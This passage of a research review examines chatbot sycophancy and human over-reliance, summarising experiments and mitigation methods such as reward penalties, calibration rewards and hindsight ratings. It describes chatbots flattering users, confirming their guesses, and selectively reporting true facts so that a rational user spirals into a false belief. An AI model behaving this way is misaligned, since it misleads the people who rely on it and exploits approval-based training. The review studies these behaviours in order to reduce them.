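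Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none. People who generally trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check, although the researchers measured trust after the task, which may have influenced it. Participants were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. This is a failure of calibrated trust whatever the chatbot's manner, because checking is most useful when an answer is wrong.

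Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. The estimate for visits to ordinary websites suggests less checking with the warm chatbot, but its margin of error runs from a 90 per cent cut in the odds to a threefold increase. Participants also rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so the difference in warmth being tested was mild.

Warmth made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The estimated effect is 0.72 in log-odds, so someone who would accept the neutral chatbot's wrong answers half the time would accept the warm one's about 67 per cent of the time. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because it was statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.030), while the effect on right answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). But the two effects were almost the same size, 0.72 and 0.66. Warmth apparently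 doubled the odds of accepting either kind of answer, which looks more like a greater willingness to accept answers in general than a reduced ability to tell right from wrong.

These results don't settle whether Maynard's hypothesis or automation bias better explains why people neglect to check. An assistant's manner influenced what people accepted, as Maynard would expect, but there is no clear sign that it influenced how often they checked. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four treated it as a reason for distrust.

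Visiting ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the chatbot's answer and stopped checking once a single source confirmed it. Another explanation may be that the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and made the chatbot's wrong answers match the most common mistakes in search results. For example, a Wikipedia entry ranks Venezuela above Colombia for plant species, as the chatbot's wrong answer did. Someone who checked carefully could therefore become more confident in the error.

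#### Puzzles that people could check in their heads

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that people could solve without an outside source. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Across three experiments, 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions determined whether it gave right or wrong answers. Participants consulted it on more than half of the trials.

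In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Consulting it also made people more confident, even after errors. A related study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), reports that people are less willing to admit they don't know something when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

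Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", but following the assistant could be a sensible policy. On their figures, doing so would raise average accuracy as long as the assistant was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. The 15-point fall shows that some people gave up answers they would have got right alone, but we can't tell from it whether fluency or warmth persuaded them, because the experimenters varied the assistant's accuracy but not its manner.

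### How a rational listener can be misled

Someone with a false belief may have reasoned well from the evidence she received. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a listener who updates her beliefs perfectly and still becomes convinced of something false.

In their model, a user starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe, which they are. In each round she voices one of the two views, and the surer she is of a view, the more often she voices it. The chatbot then finds two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines, and reports one of them. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the true view; otherwise it supports the false one. An impartial chatbot picks between the two facts at random. A factual but sycophantic chatbot also reports only real facts, but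 whenever it has one that supports what the user has just said, it reports that one.

The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. By Bayes' rule, she should therefore multiply her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of whichever view each fact supports. If she has just said that vaccines are dangerous, the sycophantic chatbot will have a misleading fact to offer unless both facts point towards the truth, and the chance of at least one misleading fact is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If she has said that they are safe, it will report a misleading fact only when it has nothing else, with a chance of 0.4² = 0.16. When her belief in the false view is p, the overall chance that the next fact misleads her is:

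p × 0.64 + (1 − p) × 0.16 = 0.16 + 0.48p

At p = 0.5, the sycophantic chatbot would mislead her 40 per cent of the time, the same as an impartial one. Three misleading facts in a row, which an impartial chatbot could also produce by chance, would raise her belief that vaccines are dangerous to 77 per cent. An impartial chatbot would still mislead her only 40 per cent of the time, so its later facts would tend to weaken that belief. The sycophantic one would now mislead her 53 per cent of the time, so its later facts would tend to strengthen it. This happens whenever she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the false view. She will be 99 per cent sure once the misleading facts outnumber the others by 12.

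Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user reached 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood. About half of users did when the chatbot was sycophantic in every reply and free to invent facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but it stayed above the rate for an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. A user who looked up every fact from the restricted chatbot would find them all correct.

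They then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and she estimated how sycophantic it was as the conversation went on. The warning helped a great deal, especially when the chatbot invented facts to please her in most of its replies, because that pattern was easy to detect. Sycophancy was harder to detect when the chatbot chose true facts to please her, and a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled some warned users.

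Such failures must be rare, though, for a listener this well informed. If she starts at even odds and is right about which chatbots are possible and how common each is, then by Bayes' rule she will reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1 per cent of conversations on average. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small rate matters when a product has hundreds of millions of users. Real people also know much less than she does about how an assistant selects its evidence.

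This complicates the hypothesis that an assistant's manner weakens scrutiny, because the user in the model never becomes less careful. She is misled because she has only one source and is wrong about how it chooses what to report. The model leaves out the obvious defence, consulting another source, so it can't predict whether people will check less. But it explains why someone who judges each statement carefully might still need to check elsewhere.

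#### A test with people

Batista and Griffiths reached a similar conclusion from a slightly different model, in which the chatbot generates examples to fit the user's current theory. In this model, such examples make each user surer of her initial theory but, averaged over many users, bring beliefs no closer to the truth. They tested this with a version of a classic puzzle, in which 557 people saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and guessed the rule behind them. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed participants two more sequences, and after each one they guessed again and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people start with a narrower guess, such as "increases by two".

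| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule (%) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5 | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1 | −20.6 |
| Told to fit the participant's guess | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9 | +5.4 |

A chatbot given no special instructions had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The rise in confidence was small, and most of the gap between the first and last rows comes from people who lost confidence when random examples contradicted them. More people in the random condition left without giving a final rating, which could have affected the comparison.

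In a fifth condition, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants enthusiastically, without saying how to choose examples. 11.8 per cent of these participants found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. This suggests that the choice of evidence did more harm than a flattering tone, though the researchers don't report testing that difference. Unlike in the original puzzle, participants couldn't propose their own sequences, so the experiment doesn't measure checking. It also doesn't show that training for approval made the chatbot confirm people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths mention this as one possible cause, but the chatbot may also have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it.

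### People often trust machines too little

In other experiments, however, people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-written, even if they were true or written by a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when it did better than a human forecaster.

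The same happened in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, even when it was right. When asked how they had decided, 31 people said they distrusted chatbots by default, and 19 said they trusted them. In an experiment that showed people only wrong answers, those who distrusted chatbots would seem vigilant, although they were rejecting correct answers too.

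In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied how such distrust changes with experience. In two experiments with 675 people, some participants repeatedly decided whether to invest ten points in one of two candidates. Before deciding, they could ask each candidate a question and read the replies. Investing tripled the points, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. Some candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. On average, the bots returned about 19 points, while human candidates returned 11 or 12.

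When investors were not told which candidates were bots, they chose bots and people about equally often. The bots' replies were more than twice as long as people's, and the bots were more generous, but investors did not learn to prefer them. They underestimated what the bots would return and gradually came to expect too much from people, apparently because they credited human candidates with the bots' generosity. The even split suggests that fluent, full replies do not automatically win trust, since investors would otherwise have favoured the bots from the start.

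The second experiment, with 300 people, compared this with a version that labelled every candidate as a human or a bot. At first the labels counted against the bots. Investors who chose a candidate picked a human 59 per cent of the time in the first two rounds, but only 42 per cent of the time in the last five of the ten rounds. By the final round they expected about 18 points from a bot, which was close to the true average but still somewhat too low.

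These participants were judging generosity, not the truth of an answer, and at the end of every round they saw exactly what each candidate had returned. The experiment shows that people can learn how far to trust a machine when feedback is quick and clear. It is weaker evidence that people will learn this by asking an assistant ordinary questions, because many of the assistant's mistakes go unnoticed.

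### Which of Maynard's predictions have been tested?

Maynard expects assistants to weaken scrutiny less when people have been warned, know that the stakes are high, see the assistant's errors, know the subject well or are comparing several sources. Researchers have tested some of these conditions, but they mostly measured belief or accuracy rather than how much people checked.

Warnings have the best support, because brief instruction about how language models persuade made people harder to persuade on political questions. But noticing flattery doesn't always protect people. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, yet their delusions continued. In studies their paper cites, some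 people who noticed an assistant's flattery became sceptical, while others considered it valid or even welcome.

The evidence on stakes gives less support to Maynard's prediction. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them how they had done. This changed how well people performed overall, but a wrong assistant still lowered their accuracy. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study also accepted more wrong answers after the model's training, even though they earned more for correct verdicts. Earning money for correct answers is not much like making a decision about one's health, so Maynard could still be right about serious choices. However, high stakes help only people who recognise them, and the woman with the cold saw no danger in taking antibiotics.

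Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their results can't separate the effect of seeing errors from the effect of being paid. Jiang and colleagues provide better support for that prediction, though their evidence comes from a game.

Yazan and colleagues found the opposite of what Maynard expects about expertise. Participants who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it. But people can feel familiar with a topic without knowing it well, and a specialist might have done better. Participants who knew more about chatbots were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often. All participants could compare sources, but that alone did not prevent people from accepting wrong answers.

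#### Are sophisticated users more vulnerable?

Maynard suggests that educated and able users may be at greater risk, which he calls the "intelligent user trap". They tend to use assistants more and to make them part of their own thinking, so an assistant's suggestions may start to feel like their own ideas. They may also be too confident that they would notice a problem, or watch for the wrong kind. A programmer might catch every faulty line of code without noticing that the assistant has influenced how she framed the task. Clever people can also be better at defending beliefs they already hold. Maynard cites studies by Kahan and colleagues in which people who were better with numbers disagreed more along political lines, because they used their skill selectively.

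The available evidence mostly points the other way. Shaw and Nave found that people with lower fluid intelligence, and people who enjoy effortful thinking less, followed the assistant more. But people who are good at puzzles may reject a wrong answer because they have already solved the puzzle, and they might respond differently to an answer they couldn't work out themselves. Maynard is also concerned with months of use on open-ended work, which short puzzles can't reproduce.

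Heavy use may both weaken and strengthen people's scrutiny. In Yazan and colleagues' sample, people who used chatbots more often trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33) and understood them better (0.41). People who trusted chatbots more tended to check less, while those who understood them better tended to give better answers when the chatbot was wrong.

An often-cited 2025 survey of 666 people by Gerlich found that those who used AI tools more often tended to score lower on critical thinking. This is a correlation, and Maynard warns against reading it as proof that AI use erodes critical thinking. People less inclined to think critically may use AI more, or something else, such as a shortage of time, might explain both. The survey also compares people with each other, so it can't show that anyone's thinking changed.

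### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares how much people check a model's answers before and after its preference training. Yazan and colleagues used instructions to change a chatbot's manner, Shaw and Nave changed its accuracy, and Batista and Griffiths changed the evidence it supplied. In Kubsch's view, vigilance also has not been tested as a measured disposition, especially when an AI is confidently wrong.

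The missing experiment would compare answers to the same questions from two versions of one model, saved just before and just after preference training. Training can also change how often a model is right, so the researchers would need to keep only the pairs of answers that reach the same conclusion and make the same factual claims. Each participant would see answers from only one version, some right and some wrong. Participants would need a reason to care about the answers and an easy way to look them up, and software would record what they did without anyone asking them to check. Ideally, a competent search would lead to the right answer for each question.

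If people checked the trained version's answers less often, that would support the whole chain from training to weaker scrutiny. If they checked just as often but accepted more wrong answers, as the warm chatbot's users apparently did, their criterion or sensitivity would have changed, and researchers could tell which from the proportion of right answers they accepted. If nothing changed, the training stage would be an unlikely cause, although the model's fluency from pretraining might still matter. A third group could see the trained version's answers reworded in plain, impersonal language, to test whether any effect came from the answers' style.

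The experiment would have to be larger than the one by Yazan and colleagues, in which nearly three quarters of participants visited ordinary websites either for every question or for none. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group, compared with roughly 100 in that study, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share of people who check.

If preference training makes a model leave out caveats or invent supporting evidence, matching the answers would also remove those differences. A separate comparison of unedited answers would show training's overall effect on how many false claims people accept, but not how much of that effect came from weaker scrutiny.

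## Can an assistant stay useful without weakening scrutiny?

Developers can change the reward that shapes a model, the written rules they train it to follow, or the way it presents its answers. Teachers can help people judge what they read. Any one of these changes may solve only part of the problem. An assistant that has stopped flattering people may still sound certain when it is guessing, and a reader who has learned to spot flattery may not notice.

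### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward so that training does not make the model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Many models would meet this condition, including one that never answers, so they look for the one closest, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the model ordinary training would have produced.

That distance depends on the share of answers that agree and on the mix of answers within the agreeing and correcting groups. Only the share has to change, so the closest model keeps both mixes and scales down the weight of every agreeing answer by the same factor. Subtracting a fixed penalty, λ, from the score of every agreeing answer does this, because the reweighting formula turns the penalty into a factor of exp(−βλ).

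To find the right penalty, let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Training on the corrected reward gives:

odds of agreement after training = odds in the base policy × (m₁ / m₀) × exp(−βλ)

The odds return to their starting value when the last two factors multiply to one:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, ordinary training already makes agreement rarer, and the penalty is zero.

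Suppose again that 20 per cent of the base policy's answers agree with the woman with the cold, and that agreement scores 0.5 higher. The ratio m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5β), so the penalty λ is 0.5 for any β. Ordinary training at β = 2 would have raised agreement to 40 per cent. With the penalty it stays at 20 per cent, so one answer in five still recommends the antibiotics. A penalty of 1 would cut agreement to 8 per cent, but it would change the model more than the condition requires.

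When scores vary within each group, the penalty needed depends on how hard the developer trains (β). In the earlier case, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 per cent of corrections score 0 and 1 per cent score 3. The penalty needed is then 0.83 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 2 and zero at β = 3.

Working out λ for every prompt would take a lot of work and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all false beliefs. This penalty controls only the average rate of agreement across prompts. Suppose the base policy agrees 20 per cent of the time on each of two prompts, and agreeing scores one point higher than not agreeing on the first prompt but the same on the second. At β = 2, a shared penalty of 0.65 keeps the average at 20 per cent, but the policy agrees 33 per cent of the time on the first prompt and 6 per cent on the second.

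The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. Suppose a developer applied it to every user, and one asked whether she was right that antibiotics don't work on colds. If 80 per cent of the base policy's answers agree with her and score 0.5 higher than the rest, ordinary training at β = 2 would raise the share of right answers to 92 per cent, but the penalty would hold it at 80 per cent.

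The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, a small classifier, or a probe that detects agreement from a model's internal activity. But people often imply their views instead of stating them, and an answer can endorse a view through what it leaves out. Any detector will make mistakes, and training against it may favour answers that exploit those mistakes.

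In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) offer a more precise rule for what to flag. An answer is sycophantic only if it shifts towards a cue from the user, such as an opinion, and becomes less sound as a result. The rule would allow sympathy for the woman's cold, or a change of mind in response to new evidence. It would flag an answer that built on her premise without examining it, even if every sentence in the answer were true. Li and colleagues have so far tried the rule on only 48 items, and judging whether an answer has become less sound is harder than detecting agreement.

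Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their minimal penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from a reward model's scores and found less sycophancy when they used the new scores to choose among answers. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of an assistant's usefulness than this cruder one.

### Rewarding honest confidence

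Other rewards target false certainty. The model states a probability along with its answer, and the reward depends on both:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated probability. If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right and the model states 70 per cent, the squared term lowers the reward by 0.21 on average. If the model states 98 per cent, the average reduction is 0.29, so exaggerating no longer increases the reward. A model that states its true chance of being right, p, receives an average reward of p², so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

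In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of this kind and reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy. The method requires questions with known answers, which rules out much of the advice people ask for. It also improves only the model's calibration, so a developer might still train the surrounding prose to sound sure.

### Rating advice after its consequences

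People who rate advice at the end of a conversation have to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Suppose a shopper asks whether a television has 8K resolution, and it doesn't. If the assistant says yes, the shopper might give it five stars immediately but one star after unpacking the television. If it honestly says no, it might get three stars both times. Collecting ratings after the television is unpacked, rather than immediately, would therefore reward the honest answer instead of the false one.

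*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping task like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. It used simulated consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and could hurt people. A language model played the customer, chose whether to buy, found out whether the product met its requirement, and only then compared the assistants' service. The simulated outcome did not depend on what the assistant had claimed, so the assistant could not improve its rating by raising false hopes, even if the simulation was sometimes wrong.

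The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. One version was trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the simulated outcome. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the requirement and up to 1 if it met it, with less if the participant overpaid. Buying nothing scored 0.

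| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret (%) | 64 | 23 |

Liang and colleagues also found that, with the second version, people's first ratings rose and fell with the real value of their decisions. With the version trained on immediate ratings, they found no significant relationship. The better training apparently made first impressions more informative, so shoppers could do well without becoming more suspicious. This is unusually direct evidence that changing a reward can help the people who rely on the answers, though the study used a small model, prewritten replies and requirements assigned to participants.

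The benefit spread only partly to other behaviour. On a separate test of sycophancy, the original model scored 68.5 per cent, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 70.0 per cent, and the version trained on later ratings scored 66.7 per cent.

Consequences can also mislead a rater. The woman's cold would clear up with or without antibiotics, so a rating given after she recovered might be even more favourable than one given before. This kind of feedback catches mistakes that show up in the outcome, but to catch hers, the simulation would have to show the rater what would have happened without the tablets.

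### Comparing a model's answers with one another

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to reduce sycophancy without telling the model which answers were right. They drew 64 answers to the same true-or-false question, each time including a user's opinion. With every answer, the model also predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The reward came from the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec devised in 2004 for surveys that have no answer key:

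score = log(share of the group giving this answer / share the group predicted) − prediction error

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the 64 predictions. The prediction error measures how far the prediction submitted with an answer was from the actual split. An answer scores higher when it is more common than the group expected. Prelec reasoned that someone who holds a view has some evidence that others hold it too, so she should expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. Repeating the user's opinion provides no such evidence.

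Suppose 60 per cent of the model's answers are "false", based on its own knowledge, and 40 per cent are "true", following the user. If the predictions give each answer 50 per cent, "false" gets a reward of log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and "true" gets −0.22, before a small deduction that is the same for both. But if the predictions put "true" at only 30 per cent, following the user gets 0.29 and disagreeing gets −0.15. The method therefore relies on the model learning to predict how often its own answers follow the user. In four of five runs with different versions of the reward, sycophancy rose for a while early in training, as this account would suggest.

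The main test put 100 questions to SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters. When the user stated an opinion, the model changed 23 per cent of its answers before training and 4 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy when the user did so rose from 80 to 93 per cent. But the same training made little difference on these questions for three of four other models. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

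Training on examples with known answers reduced the rate of changed answers to 1 per cent, and the method used about 80 times as much computation as that training. The method is therefore mainly of interest where nobody can supply the answers. The explanation of why it works is also incomplete, because rewarding only good predictions, which should not favour one answer over another, cut the rate by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward.

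In another run, the model gave the same answer to almost every question, so it scored well on one version of the sycophancy test. A model that never changes its answer to suit the user may therefore be ignoring the question. Even when the method works, it pushes a model towards what it has already learned as true. If a model had learned that antibiotics cure colds, the training would make it stick to that mistake more firmly.

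### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave, and train it to comply. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to avoid flattery and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. It also compares trust in Claude to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia. Anthropic considers such trust appropriate if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is, which is close to the definition of calibrated trust.

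OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has included a rule against sycophancy since February 2025. Under this rule, the assistant should help users rather than flatter them, and the facts in its answer shouldn't change with how a question is phrased. OpenAI also forbids the assistant from steering people in pursuit of its own agenda.

These documents show what the companies want, which helps in judging whether a behaviour is a fault, but they are weak evidence of what the models do. OpenAI already had its rule in force when it released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw for flattery. Both companies have since reported falls in sycophancy, but those results come from comparing whole models that differ in many ways, so they can't show how much the written rules contributed.

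Small experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that changing the written criteria used to grade a model can change how often it agrees inappropriately. Turning a user's assertion into a neutral question may work better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, as it did in a 2026 study by Dubois and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Mytsyk and colleagues. For the woman with the cold, the question would be whether antibiotics help, with her own opinion left out.

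### Hedges, explanations and sources

Maynard suggests that assistants should express appropriate uncertainty and point out their limits, so that people can better judge their reliability from their manner. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The hedges made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but people still accepted some of them.

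A hedge helps most when it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are right, and it hedges 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones. A hedged answer is then right 25 per cent of the time, and an unhedged one 67 per cent. If the assistant hedged every answer, the hedges would waste the reader's time because they wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

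Explanations are less dependable. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose participants solved mazes with an AI's help, found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. An explanation that only makes an answer more persuasive would not have this advantage.

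In a later experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the assistant gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In the signal detection terms Kubsch uses, explanations shifted people's criterion, making them readier to accept any answer, while sources and visible contradictions seem to have improved their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Preference training could remove some of the contradictions that help people reject wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found that their model's arguments became more consistent after training even when its answers were wrong.

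Links are easy to add, but they only help people who use them or treat a missing link as a warning. In the study described earlier, ChatGPT users clicked on references only about 12 per cent of the time, so better sources alone would leave most answers unchecked.

### Making people answer first

An interface can also require people to think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI system. In some versions, people had to decide for themselves before seeing the system's recommendation, wait for it to appear, or ask to see it. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations in these versions than when the system simply showed a recommendation with an explanation.

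People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Using them for every question would lose much of the speed that makes an assistant worth using, so the designs suit decisions where a mistake would be serious.

In a conversation, asking people to answer first could also backfire, because a sycophantic model can agree with whatever they say. The woman with the cold had already given her answer, and the assistant agreed with it. An interface that asks for people's views first should keep those views from the model until it has replied.

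### Teaching vigilance

Kubsch objects that protection built into an interface ends when the learner leaves it. A school can choose a carefully designed assistant, but its pupils will use others at home. He therefore wants people to develop vigilance as a disposition they take with them.

He means being willing to act on a doubt even when a confident answer makes the doubt tempting to ignore. A student who can't resolve the doubt herself should take the question to someone who can.

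Kubsch would start with a supported partnership between student and assistant, then gradually withdraw the support as the student takes over the evaluation. Judging someone else's work is a different skill from producing your own, so if the aim is for students to derive a result themselves, they should write the derivation and have the assistant comment on it.

Teaching people to be more suspicious in general would be a poor solution. Suppose a reader accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If the teaching halves her odds of accepting either kind, she will accept 67 per cent of right answers and 25 per cent of wrong ones. With an assistant that is right nine times in ten, she will reject about 12 more right answers out of every 100 answers she sees, and only one or two more wrong ones.

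The case for teaching the disposition is still theoretical. Teaching it would also do little for the woman with the cold, who had no doubt to act on. Kubsch accepts that vigilance requires relevant knowledge, and he expects students to differ in both. Giving every student the same assistant could therefore widen the gap between well-prepared students and the rest.

### Would greater accuracy be enough?

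If an assistant were nearly always right, people would be right to trust it because of that record. Greater accuracy would help even those who never check its answers, whereas hedges and forced reflection slow people down even when the assistant is right. This suggests that developers should concentrate on making answers accurate, so that people's trust becomes warranted.

Maynard replies that the habit of accepting good answers carries over to subjects where the assistant is weaker. Kubsch similarly warns that a student who accepts a correct explanation because it sounds authoritative will accept the next explanation too, right or wrong.

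Both sides can be right about the same person. Suppose that 95 of her 100 questions are routine and five are unusual. The assistant gets 10 per cent of the routine ones wrong and 30 per cent of the unusual ones. She checks half of all answers and catches every mistake in those, so she accepts 4.75 routine mistakes and 0.75 unusual ones on average. A new version then gets only 1 per cent of routine questions wrong, with no improvement on the unusual ones, and she stops checking:

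| | Routine mistakes accepted | Unusual mistakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, half of answers checked | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| New version, no answers checked | 0.95 | 1.50 |

With the better assistant, she accepts fewer than half as many mistakes overall, which supports the case for accuracy. But she accepts twice as many on unusual questions, which is the harm Maynard has in mind. If a mistake on an unusual question does more than about five times as much harm as a mistake on a routine one, the better assistant has left her worse off.

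The disagreement therefore depends on whether people keep checking an assistant's answers where it is weak, and on how serious its remaining mistakes are. Yazan and colleagues found that people were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, which supports Maynard's view. The investors studied by Jiang and colleagues did learn how far to trust machines, but they saw the result of every decision. Neither experiment tested whether a habit formed on one subject carries over to another. Researchers could test this by giving people a long run of questions to answer with help from an assistant that is either very accurate or only fairly accurate. They could then move everyone to a subject on which the assistant often fails and record who checks its answers.

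To be accurate, an assistant would also have to avoid selecting facts to suit the user. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that reported only real facts could still mislead a user by choosing the ones that supported her view.

### Do users penalise a more candid assistant?

A developer that makes its assistant agree less with users may lose customers to one that doesn't. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiment were more willing to use sycophantic models again, and OpenAI offered a friendlier personality after some users found GPT-5 cold. The low ratings for Buçinca and colleagues' most protective designs also suggest this risk.

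The shopping experiment is evidence against a large drop in ratings when an assistant is more truthful. At the end of the conversation, people rated the more truthful assistant only 0.05 points lower out of five. With about 100 people using each version, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 points, so a modest drop is still possible. Once people knew the outcome, they rated the truthful assistant more than a point higher. A company that measured satisfaction at that later stage would therefore have a commercial reason to prefer the truthful assistant, at least for products whose faults customers discover.

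Users may also dislike a cold manner rather than the correction itself. By Li and colleagues' definition, an assistant can be warm without being sycophantic, so a developer might keep the friendly tone and remove only unwarranted agreement. This may be hard to train, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that making models warmer also made them more likely to endorse false beliefs.
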